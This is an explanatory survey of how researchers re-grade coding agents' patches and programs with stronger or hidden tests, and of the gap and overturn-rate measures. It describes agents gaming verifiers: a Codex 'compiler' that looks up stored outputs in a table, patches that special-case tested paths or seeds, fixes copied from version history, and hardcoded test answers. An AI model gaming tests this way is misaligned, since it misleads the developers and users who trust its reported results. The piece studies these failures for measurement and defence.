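# Re-grading the work of coding agents with stricter or hidden checks

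## What re-grading is and how the gap is calculated

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work on its own. It receives a task in ordinary language, reads files, runs commands, edits code and stops when it judges the work finished. One complete attempt, including its actions, outputs and final product, is called a rollout. An automatic check usually decides whether the rollout counts as a success. Re-grading means scoring the same recorded rollout again with a different check, normally a stricter one that the agent could not optimise against, and comparing the two results.

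A verifier is whatever turns a rollout into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes verifiers made of code (test suites and scripts), language models acting as judges, and people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can fail a valid solution that whoever wrote it did not foresee. Human review is slow and expensive, but the guide treats it as the gold standard. In re-grading, the original verifier supplied the training signal or the first published score, and the second verifier scores the rollout again.

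The score has two uses. In an evaluation, it goes into a table or leaderboard and the model does not change. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, and the training algorithm makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. A simpler kind of training keeps only the rollouts that passed and trains a model to imitate them. The public data set behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, consists of 5,016 rollouts selected this way. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) points out that the tests acted as the reward there, since only passing work was included. A verifier's mistake makes the reported score wrong in an evaluation, but in training it leads the model to repeat whatever earned the pass.

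### One bug fix and the records it leaves

Much of the research on re-grading uses tasks in which an agent repairs a bug in a public software repository. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The agent receives a bug report or feature request, along with the code as it stood before the developers addressed it, and must produce a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then applies the patch and runs tests, at least one of which must have failed before the developers' own change (the reference patch) and passed after it. A median of 51 further tests check that existing functions still work. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix counts as a failure, just as having no valid patch does.

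A patch can satisfy this procedure and still be wrong, as happened with a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy crashed when a user created a point with the coordinates 1 and 2, giving an error that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. In this mode, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number returned a value that Python treats as true, whatever the input. The developers rewrote the safety check to test whether the imaginary part was zero. The agent CodeStory instead made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off. This stopped the crash and passed the tests, so the benchmark counted the bug as solved, although SymPy would now accept a point that did have an imaginary coordinate. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed the fault with one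 additional test, which builds such a point and expects an error that only the developers' patch produces.

They could do this after the agent had finished because the patch was still available. A patch is a small text file, and for SWE-bench the official evaluation service needs only that file and the task's identifier. But a patch covers only the code, and other tasks ask for a running system or a set of output files. For those tasks, the useful record is the machine's final state, usually saved as a container (an isolated copy of the software environment). *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-graded rollouts from five coding benchmarks and used the final container for two of them.

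The trajectory is the step-by-step record of a rollout: the commands, their output and the model's reasoning where its developer releases it. It can show where a solution came from. If an agent finds the developers' fix in the repository's version history and copies it, the patch will be good, and only the trajectory will show that the agent looked it up.

A trajectory can also partly replace missing records. One public training set contained no patches, so Rajan rebuilt them by replaying the edits in each trajectory. In another experiment in the same audit, the stored data included only excerpts of the agent's files, so two suspicious tasks could not be settled by execution. A first attempt to extract patches from the SWE-agent-LM data dropped source files that agents had created, which would have made some complete solutions look incomplete.

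### Re-grading and re-running

Re-grading scores an agent's existing rollout again without changing it, so any difference in score must come from the scoring. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a command for this. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, a user can apply a new scorer to a saved log without regenerating any model output, and the software keeps the old scores alongside the new ones by default.

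Re-running means having the agent attempt the task again in a changed environment, such as one without the version history. This produces new rollouts, so both the behaviour and the score may differ. Some of the difference will be noise, and Anthropic's guide warns that a task that passed in one run might fail in the next. Some will be adaptation, because an agent that can no longer use its old shortcut may solve the task honestly, find another shortcut, or fail.

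The two procedures can therefore give different figures for the same agent and both be correct. Re-grading measures how much of the recorded credit was unearned, while re-running measures how many bugs the agent fixes without the shortcut. Suppose an agent copied the published fix in 18 of its 70 passes. A judge who reads the trajectories would overturn all 18. If the history were removed, the agent might still fix ten of those bugs on its own, and the re-run would show only eight fewer passes.

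New rollouts also change the set of passes from which a researcher computes a rate. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a comparison of two Anthropic models on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same type. It confirmed exploits on 36 of the 49 tasks that Claude Fable 5 passed, and on 4 of the 36 that its successor, Fable 5.1, passed. Fable 5 had used an exploit on 12 of the 13 tasks that only it passed. Fable 5.1 did not exploit those 12 tasks and failed them. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's exploit rate was still 66.7%, so the smaller set of passes explains only about 7 points of the fall from 73.5% to 11.1%.

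### The gap and the overturn rate

Every re-graded rollout has two verdicts, so the results fit into a table with four cells. In an invented example of 100 rollouts, the original verifier passes 70. The second verifier, applied to all 100, rejects 18 of those 70 and accepts 3 of the 30 that had failed.

| | Second verifier: pass | Second verifier: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original verifier: pass** | 52 (*a*) | 18 (*b*) | 70 |
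| **Original verifier: fail** | 3 (*c*) | 27 (*d*) | 30 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The gap is the pass rate under the original verifier minus the pass rate under the second, which here is 70% − 55% = 15 percentage points. The 52 rollouts that pass both times cancel out, so for *N* rollouts the gap equals (*b* − *c*)/*N*. The 18 rollouts in cell *b* are overturned passes, and the overturn rate is their share of all original passes, *b*/(*a* + *b*), or 18/70 = 25.7%.

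The overturn rate shows how far to trust a single reported pass, while the gap shows how far the headline score would move. The two measures can rank benchmarks differently. Yao and colleagues overturned 53.6% of the passes on SWE-Marathon (15 of 28) and 43.5% on DeepSWE (1,240 of 2,848). But the gap was slightly larger on DeepSWE, at 19.9 points against 19.0, because agents had passed 45.7% of the rollouts there and only 35.4% on SWE-Marathon. Luo and colleagues use "integrity gap" to mean the share of passes that they judge unearned, which corresponds to the overturn rate rather than the gap.

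Many rollouts are never re-graded. Yao and colleagues re-graded only the 4,487 passes among 8,862 rollouts. They overturned 1,545 of them, or 34.4%, which lowered the pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%, a gap of 17.4 points. Cell *c* is zero in this calculation because they did not re-grade the failures. Re-grading only the passes in the invented example would give a gap of 18 points instead of 15, but the overturn rate would stay at 25.7%.

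How much this matters depends on the original tests. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks, which found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions. A fairer verifier would pass those solutions, but a study that re-grades only rollouts that passed the original tests would miss them. If the second verifier consists of the old tests plus some new ones, cell *c* must be empty unless the tests are unreliable, because a rollout that failed the old tests will fail them again.

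Both verdicts concern the same rollouts, so the sampling error of the gap is smaller than the two pass rates alone would suggest. The gap's standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*)/*N*, or 4.3 points in the example, compared with 6.8 points for two independent sets of 100 rollouts with pass rates of 70% and 55%. The formula assumes that the rollouts are independent. Several attempts at the same task usually are not, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

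### Four reasons for an overturned pass

An overturned pass establishes that two acts of scoring disagreed. It does not establish why, and the agent may have done nothing improper.

The agent may have taken a shortcut, meaning a way to earn the score without doing the task as intended. In the SWE-agent-LM training data, Rajan found a patch with a special rule for the exact path that the test checked. Another patch detected the random seeds used in the test and returned answers from a table the agent had written.

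Honest work can also be wrong or incomplete. The SymPy patch is probably an example, since it rests on a poor diagnosis of the bug and contains nothing aimed at the tests. Another patch in Rajan's audit seems to be one too. It is for a registry of lexers (components that split source code into meaningful units) and loads only 400 of the 589 available. Both patches would mislead a user of the benchmark as much as a shortcut would, but they suggest a weakness in the agent's ability or care.

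In other cases the second verifier is wrong. It can fail correct work, which is a false rejection, or pass incorrect work, which is a false acceptance. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits and ran them on the reference patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Re-grading with unscreened tests of that quality would reject a lot of correct work. Running every new test on the reference patch first removes the worst ones, but a test that passes this screen can still be too narrow, for example if it requires results in an order that the task never specified.

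Chance also accounts for some overturned passes. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the code unchanged, often because it depends on timing, network access or random numbers. Scoring the stored rollouts twice with the original verifier helps estimate how often this happens. Rajan ran a similar check on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by rebuilding the final state of 147 passing rollouts and applying the original verifier again, and 142 passed. Rajan gives no cause for the other five failures, which could be due to flaky tests or imperfect reconstruction.

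So neither the 15 points nor the 25.7% in the invented example is a shortcut rate, even after correcting for the second verifier's own errors. The figures can also be too low, because some shortcuts pass a second test suite. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reviewed 251 patches that had passed SWE-bench and reports that for 32.67% of them, the issue description or comments supplied to the model already contained the solution. It treats incorrect patches that passed as a separate problem. A correct solution copied from a comment will pass any fair test, so it stays among the 52 in the table.

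### Origins in program repair and reinforcement learning

The problem is older than language-model agents. Researchers in automated program repair, a branch of software engineering, build tools that generate candidate patches and check them against a project's tests. They call a patch that passes "plausible". Under the current definitions, given in *ComPass* (2026), a plausible patch is correct if it behaves the same way as the fix the developers intended, and overfitting if it does not. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (2019) credits the distinction between plausible and correct patches to an earlier study of repair tools for the C language. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) recounts that by 2015, Qi and colleagues had found overfitting rates of 92% to 98% for three repair techniques, and Smith and colleagues had described how overfitting patches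 can fail on held-out tests, which check the same task but were never shown to the tool. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, place SWE-bench in this tradition, with the difference that its tasks come without tests that expose the bug. Wang and colleagues adopted the word "plausible" for coding agents' patches. Reinforcement learning similarly distinguishes the proxy reward, which the training process can compute, from the true reward, which expresses what the designers want but often cannot be computed. An agent strongly optimized to raise the proxy reward may do so while the true reward stays flat or falls. In re-grading, the original verifier is the proxy and the second verifier stands in for the true reward. The second verifier is also a proxy, but the agent has not been trained to exploit its particular weaknesses.

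## Scoring saved patches again with stronger tests

SWE-bench takes its tests from pull requests, which are changes that developers submit to a project for review. A developer who fixes a bug usually adds a test to show that the fix works. That test only has to confirm the developer's own patch, but a benchmark uses it to separate good patches from bad ones among dozens of attempts by agents, some based on a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

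### Why a project's own tests accept wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in these tests. A coverage gap occurs when the tests never run some of the code that the patch affects. A semantic blind spot occurs when the tests run the code but still pass when it does the wrong thing, often because they try too few kinds of input.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, gives an example from Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, of a case that the original tests missed. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The developers tested it on data with values missing from both x and y. An IBM agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two columns no longer had the same length. The patch passed the original test but fails when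 only x has missing values, a case the reference patch handles.

SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the developers edited in the pull request, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. Wang and colleagues took 877 passing patches from three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) on SWE-bench Verified, ran every test file in each repository, and looked for tests that passed on the reference patch but failed on the agent's. To avoid blaming agents for flaky tests, they repeated each such test 20 times on the reference patch. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for trailing spaces. The full suite rejected 68 patches, or 7.8%, and lowered the agents' solve rates by 4.5 percentage points on average.

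One of the 68 patches, from CodeStory, changed how Django, a Python framework for building websites, encodes session data in an older format. It passed the tests from the pull request but failed a test elsewhere in the project, apparently because Django's existing decoder could not read the result. The benchmark could have caught this error by running the project's existing tests.

### Tests that tell two patches apart

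Even the full suite leaves out behaviour that no developer thought to test. To find it, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to search for differences between an agent's patch and the reference patch.

PatchDiff first runs the developers' tests and records the chains of function calls that lead to the changed code. It selects up to ten functions from these chains that the tests call directly. For each function, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, receives both patches, the surrounding code and sample call chains. The model writes tests that should pass on one patch and fail on the other, and gets two rounds to repair tests that fail on both. PatchDiff then runs each candidate test 20 times on both patches and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

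On 133 patches, the existing test generators Pynguin and CoverUp found no differences, while PatchDiff found differences in 56. Technical problems explain much of this result, since Pynguin produced tests for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for 40.

Across all three agents, PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference patch. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers examined a sample of 77 by hand. They judged 22 of them (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue descriptions were too vague about what the developers wanted. In one of these cases, Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when a user tried to save a figure object to a file. CodeStory's patch discarded the figure's drawing canvas on saving and left it empty after reloading, a common way to handle such crashes.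 The developers' patch kept the canvas available, and nothing in the issue indicated which behaviour was right.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did when it stopped rejecting imaginary coordinates. Six fixed only part of the bug, three added an unrelated and unwanted change, and two contained plain programming mistakes. The developers' full test suite would have caught 11 of the 22.

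To estimate the total, Wang and colleagues assumed that 28.6% of all 260 differing patches, or about 74, were wrong. They added 23 patches that had failed the full developer suite but that PatchDiff had not flagged. The two groups make up about 11% of all passing patches. They inflated the agents' solve rates by an average of 6.4 points according to the paper's text, or 6.2 according to its abstract. The estimate covers only patches that were certainly wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the share would rise from about 11% to about 31%. The result therefore depends much more on how one treats requirements that the issue left out than on sampling error, which the researchers put at about 9 points either way for their sample of 77.

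### New tests and a repaired log parser

PatchDiff writes tests for one agent's patch at a time, while UTBoost writes them for the task itself, so a benchmark can apply them to every later submission. UTBoost has GPT-4o read the issue, the tests from the pull request and an outline of the repository. The model chooses a file for the new test, then a function or class in it, then a range of lines. It then writes 61 candidate versions, most at high randomness settings for variety.

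UTBoost runs the new tests on the reference patch and on the ag patches that passed the original tests. When the results differ, two authors read the test and the patches and decide whether the original tests were inadequate. They judged the original tests inadequate for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 failed the new ones.

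In the UTBoost study, Yu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench often recorded test results incorrectly. The benchmark identifies which tests passed by searching the test log for text patterns, using a short program (a parser) for each project. Some Django tests print their name on one line and a description on the next, and the parser recorded the description as the name. It listed one test of Django's administration forms as "Regression for #9362". Yu and colleagues wrote a better parser, which changed the list of expected results for 271 of the 500 tasks. Rescoring the patches with the corrected lists overturned 79 passes.

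Together, the new tests and the new parser overturned 169 passes on SWE-bench Verified, including a few that both caught. The new parser, which read the log correctly, accounted for nearly half of these, so a large share of a verifier's errors can come from outside its tests. Scores changed only slightly. Amazon Q Developer, which had led the leaderboard, fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied for first with devlo, which fell from 54.2% to the same score.

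### Inventing wrong patches to find the weak spots

SWE-ABS takes a more aggressive approach to the same benchmark. It uses GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, and shows the model the reference patch, which UTBoost's test writer did not see.

The first stage deals with gaps in test coverage. GPT-5 writes an initial set of tests, then revises any that seem too closely tied to the reference patch. Next, program slicing identifies the lines of code that influence the changed lines or depend on them. SWE-ABS limits this search to the function or class that the patch changed, since tracing these links through a whole program would take too long. It then measures the share of these lines that the tests run, and GPT-5 writes more tests to reach the rest.

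A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it. In the second stage, GPT-5 therefore writes up to two patches for each task, called mutants, that address the issue and pass the existing tests but are subtly wrong. One example comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers, and involves a file format that uses the word "NO" to mark a missing value. The developers' patch accepts the word in any mixture of capital and small letters. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", which the original tests didn't include.

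Three language models then vote on whether the mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same way as the reference patch. If a mutant that behaves differently passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a new test that rejects it. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test it failed.

Yu and colleagues applied the resulting tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. Solve rates fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. The initial tests, which a strong model wrote with the reference patch in view, accounted for 10.34 of those points. Tests written to reach more lines added about 1 point, and tests written to catch the mutants added about 3.

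The researchers repeated the exercise on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent solved 45.89% of all tasks, compared with 78.80% on Verified. Scores fell by an average of 16.46 points under the stronger tests. The researchers had chosen the 150 tasks from those that at least one agent had passed, so this drop is not strictly comparable with the one on Verified, but harder tasks evidently do not have better tests.

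### The same patches under different tests

SWE-ABS also ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches. The solve rates for the five agents with the highest original scores were as follows.

| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 76.8% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 61.2% |
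| EPAM AI/Run + Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 75.8% | 61.8% |

TRAE solved 394 of the 500 tasks according to the original tests. UTBoost overturned 5 of those passes and SWE-ABS overturned 83, which lowered TRAE's score by 1 point and 16.6 points respectively. The agent and its patches were identical in both comparisons, so the size of the drop depends on the pair of verifiers as well as the agent. A study that reports such a drop therefore needs to specify exactly what the second verifier was.

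Even small changes to the second verifier affect how far solve rates fall. On a sample of 50 tasks, Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4.7, an open model, and left the rest of SWE-ABS unchanged. Each version overturned at least one pass on 31 tasks, but the solve rate fell by an average of 19.40 points with GPT-5 and 15.93 with GLM-4.7.

The results also depend on which patches are scored. UTBoost found inadequate tests for 26 tasks, but in the SWE-ABS comparison its tests overturned passes on only 10. The patches in the later study came from newer and better agents, which may no longer make the mistakes that UTBoost's tests were written to catch.

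Audits of DeepSWE disagree even more widely. Yao and colleagues overturned 43.5% of the passes, while Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches on version 1.1 of the benchmark with the reference solutions and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two audits used different models and rollouts, but much of the gap probably comes from their different rules for confirming an error. In Rajan's audit, 542 patches (40.3%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two model reviewers both judged 47 of these wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12, which Rajan describes as a lower bound.

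Stronger tests also change the order of the agents. Under SWE-ABS, TRAE drops from first to fifth and live-SWE-agent moves to first. Sonar Foundation Agent, which is not in the table, climbs from eighth to second. Only 3.2 points separate first place from fifth, so another set of tests might change the order again.

### A requirement the issue did not mention

The SWE-ABS paper opens with a Django task on which 25 patches passed the original test but failed the new ones. The task's code starts the command-line client of PostgreSQL, a database system, and passes it the user's password. The developers' patch converts the password to a string and stores it in PGPASSWORD, an environment variable (a named setting that one program passes to another). Python accepts only strings in environment variables, so an integer password would cause an error without the conversion. The original test used the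 password "secret". The new test uses an integer, which causes the error in the 25 patches that lack the conversion.

Yu and colleagues say the issue requires the conversion, but the issue does not mention it or passwords that are not strings. Bowring's issue, *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, proposed only setting PGPASSWORD through a newer Python function because this "simplifies the code and makes it more reliable". The discussion below the issue mentions only that some test failures needed attention.

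The new test is still defensible. A careful programmer might add the conversion without being asked, and greater reliability was one of Bowring's aims. If integer passwords had worked before the change, a patch that broke them would be a regression, and the test would be fair whatever the ticket left out. But the study covered 30 agents with one patch each, so 25 of at most 30 patches omitted the conversion. So many agents missed it most likely because the task description did not call for it.

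Wang and colleagues would probably have placed these 25 patches among their undecided cases. A test suite can only pass or fail a patch, so some of the 2,184 rejections are disagreements about unstated requirements. The SWE-ABS paper does not estimate how many. People who write held-out tests together with a task can make sure the task description covers what the tests check, but anyone strengthening an old benchmark has to work with the issue as the developers wrote it.

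### What the rejected patches got wrong

Most of the errors that stronger tests find seem to be honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that agents working on SWE-bench cannot see the tests used to score them, so they have little opportunity to tailor a patch to those tests. The errors also look like ordinary programming bugs.

Two SWE-ABS authors sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. They found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. Another 14 involved the wrong type of data, an unusual input or a count that was off by one, and the other 4 fitted none of these groups. In two examples, the mistake would not help an agent pass a test. One Django task required the "Save as new" button to appear for users with permission to add records, but the agent showed it only to users who could both add and change them. In a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, an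 agent removed the brackets around a list of index values without handling the case where the list was empty, which produced invalid code.

Wang and colleagues noticed that agents tend to do too much rather than too little. In their sample of 77, the difference in behaviour came from an extra change by the agent in 21 cases and from a missing change in only 4. Of the 22 patches that were certainly wrong, 8 failed because of a faulty addition, sometimes a safety check or special case that the developers had not wanted.

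Yu and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause, because a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write shallow solutions. They did not test this, and their own results give it little support. They also re-graded 29 models that worked only through a command line, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 74.4% to 58.0% while the much weaker GPT-4o fell from 23.2% to 16.8%. Opus lost far more percentage points, but a smaller share of its passes (22%, against 28% for GPT-4o). If training on tests were the main cause, one would expect Opus, the newer model, to lose the larger share. The comparison is rough because the two models solved different sets of tasks.

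None of this rules out shortcuts in other settings or in individual patches. Rajan compared pass rates across 134 public submissions to study a separate question, whether agents benefit from exploitable tests.

### How to check a new test

A new test can itself be wrong, so it should meet several conditions before it counts as evidence. The easiest to check is that the reference patch passes. In Rajan's experiment, 65 of 105 generated tests failed this check. Rajan examined six defective tests from a related run and found simple causes, such as an import from the wrong location, an argument supplied twice, or an expected result that was the opposite of the documented behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests, so newer models may well do better.

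A model acting as judge did not reliably detect such defects. Rajan's system had discarded the 65 tests before they reached the judge, so the evidence comes from a separate run without this filter. In that run, the judge rated a test as blocking a known exploit 24 times. Rajan could check 19 of these verdicts by running the tests, and in 14 cases the test failed on the reference patch. The judge rated 7 of the 8 exploitable tasks as now having adequate tests, but running the tests confirmed only 1.

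With the filter in place, the judge was still wrong on 16 of the 42 verdicts that Rajan could check. Each time, the reference patch passed the test, but so did the exploit. So a test aimed at a particular wrong patch must both accept the reference patch and reject the wrong one. Rajan later took 324 patches that model reviewers had judged wrong, all from a public training set, and obtained a test that met both conditions for 290 of them.

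An empty patch, which leaves the code unchanged, should also fail the test suite, or an agent could pass by doing nothing. It doesn't have to fail every test. For example, the test that exposed CodeStory's SymPy patch checks that an imaginary coordinate raises an error, and the unrepaired code would have passed it by rejecting every coordinate.

The hardest condition to check is that other correct solutions pass. A test writer who has seen the reference patch can easily mistake its incidental features for requirements. One early SWE-ABS test required the exact wording of an Astropy error message, and the revised version checked only for the essential words and the column names. A similar test for pytest, a tool that runs Python tests, passed the automatic checks. The issue concerned a crash when pytest displayed certain data. The developers' fix also happened to limit the displayed text to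 42 characters, although the function they used allows 240 by default. The generated test required the 42-character limit and would have rejected a correct fix that used a different one.

SWE-ABS's equivalent mutants are supposed to catch such tests, but they may be poor substitutes for independent solutions. GPT-5 is instructed to write wrong patches, so it produces an equivalent one only when it fails to follow instructions. In the paper's example, the mutant differs from the reference patch only by a missing comment, so no test of the program's behaviour could pass one and fail the other. A more demanding check would use patches that different people or agents wrote independently and that a reviewer found correct. Few generated test suites might pass it. On SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that Rajan cites, only 9.21% of suites written by language models both accepted the correct patches and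 rejected the incorrect ones.

Yu and colleagues inspected the SWE-ABS tests for all 500 tasks by hand. For 53 tasks (10.6%), they found tests that enforced details peculiar to the reference patch, and they corrected or removed those requirements. They call 10.6% a false-negative rate (their term for false rejections), but it is a share of tasks and does not show how many correct patches the tests rejected. Without those 53 tasks, the number of overturned passes falls from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original passes, and the average drop in solve rate shrinks from 14.56 to 11.22 points. Almost a quarter of the rejections therefore came from tasks whose tests needed correction by hand. The integer password test evidently remained after the inspection, so the inspectors seem to have accepted some requirements that appear in the developers' patch but not in the issue.

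Their other two checks provide less evidence about false rejections. In one, a human reviewer judged whether each of 100 mutants was equivalent to the reference patch and agreed with the model judges on 98. But mutants are usually close copies of the reference patch, while agents' patches can take a completely different approach, which makes equivalence harder to judge. The other check was a review that sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, with no category for patches that were actually correct.

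## Hidden tests prepared alongside the visible ones

A benchmark designer can write two test suites for a new task from the start. The agent may read and run the visible suite while it works, but it never sees the hidden one, which is used to score the finished program. Unlike SWE-bench, this design lets the agent tailor its work to some of the tests. The hidden suite measures how much of the visible score carries over to cases the agent could not check.

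The comparison is fair only if the specification (the written description of what the program must do) covers everything the hidden tests check. Otherwise a program could meet every stated requirement and still fail, much as 25 Django patches failed a test for a password conversion that the issue didn't mention.

### How SpecBench divides its tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to 30 programming tasks. They range in size from a JSON parser, whose reference solution is about 1,500 lines long, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives the specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and the visible tests. The tasks have an average of 59 visible and 93 hidden tests each.

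Each visible test covers one feature, while the hidden tests combine features as a user would. When the task is to build a SQL database, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may require all three in one query. According to the specification, users will combine features in this way. Each task comes with a reference solution that passes both the visible and the hidden tests.

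Zhao and colleagues calculate the gap by subtracting the hidden pass rate from the visible one. Their pass rate is the share of tests that one program passes, not the share of rollouts that succeed.

The researchers tested Codex (running GPT-5.2-Codex), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and the open-source agent OpenCode (running several other models). In each run, an outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and used one of three search strategies to choose which version to continue from. Linear always continues from the latest version, and Autoresearch returns to the version with the best visible score so far. AIDE, which some of the same researchers developed, explores several branches and expands the most promising one.

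Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests but much lower on the hidden ones. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. The best strategy depended on the agent. Codex achieved its highest hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. The average gap among the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout the search, and the 90th percentile often rose as the search went on.

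The largest gaps occurred on the largest tasks. For every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points according to the paper's text, or 28 in its abstract. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. Size is a poor predictor of the gap for any single run, since the fit has an R² of only 0.21. Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways a program's parts can interact, which grows much faster than the number of single-feature tests.

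If that is right, showing the agent some tests that combine features should help. It did on the SQL database, where the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth about 9 points. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help a capable agent that lacks feedback, and can make things worse when the combinations are hard to build.

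### A lookup table, a database and a compiler

The most blatant shortcut in SpecBench came from Codex on the C compiler task. A compiler translates source code into a program the machine can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

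The search strategy also contributed to the failure. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the lookup table instead because its visible score was higher. A user who received only the final product would have got a useless compiler rather than one that half worked.

Such exploits were rare. A more common failure was what Zhao and colleagues call feature isolation, in which features work separately but not together. On the SQL task, agents often wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, with no shared record of which columns a query had produced. When a query joined two tables and then grouped the rows by a column from the second, the grouping code could not find the column. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and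 colleagues' definition counts this as reward hacking, but they say it is not deliberate.

They also scored Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. It accepted them because its developers had relied on a test suite of valid programs.

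This is a real defect, but it does not fit the design well. The visible tests cover features such as arithmetic, pointers and control flow, while 61 of the 299 hidden tests check error detection, which is a separate requirement rather than a combination of those features. Nobody developed this compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so its gap shows that the two suites test different things, not that the compiler was tailored to the visible tests.

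### Whether a gap is itself reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that a program that met the specification would pass both suites, so one that passes only the visible suite has raised the visible score without achieving the goal. On this view, the agent's intentions do not matter, because a developer who relies on the visible score will be misled whether the agent memorised the answers or failed to connect the parts.

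In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues took problems from two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, and showed the model up to three tests for each. They note that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, because ordinary mistakes produce the same result.

They therefore added a check for hardcoding. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, read each solution alongside both sets of tests. It flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers chosen to satisfy them. The researchers reported flagged solutions as a share of those that passed the visible tests, because failing every visible test is not evidence that a model would avoid shortcuts.

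In two of their examples, the program would score higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, but only the first program used the test answers. For an exercise on summing squares, a model wrote a function that returned 6 for the first visible input, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else. On another exercise, which asked how long a series of attacks would keep a target poisoned, a model wrote a general solution that mishandled overlapping attacks. It passed the visible tests because none of them contained an overlap.

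On HumanEval, the hardcoding rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, rose from 4% to 41% after training on a different task in which it could cheat. The exact rates are uncertain because the monitor's agreement with human reviewers, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

Khalifa and colleagues use the simpler definition in the task they trained on. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the puzzle and its test file. A wrong answer fails the original test, so the model can pass with a wrong answer only by changing the test or the puzzle, and every such pass is a hack. In SpecBench, an honest programmer can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so a gap between the two results is not enough to show hacking.

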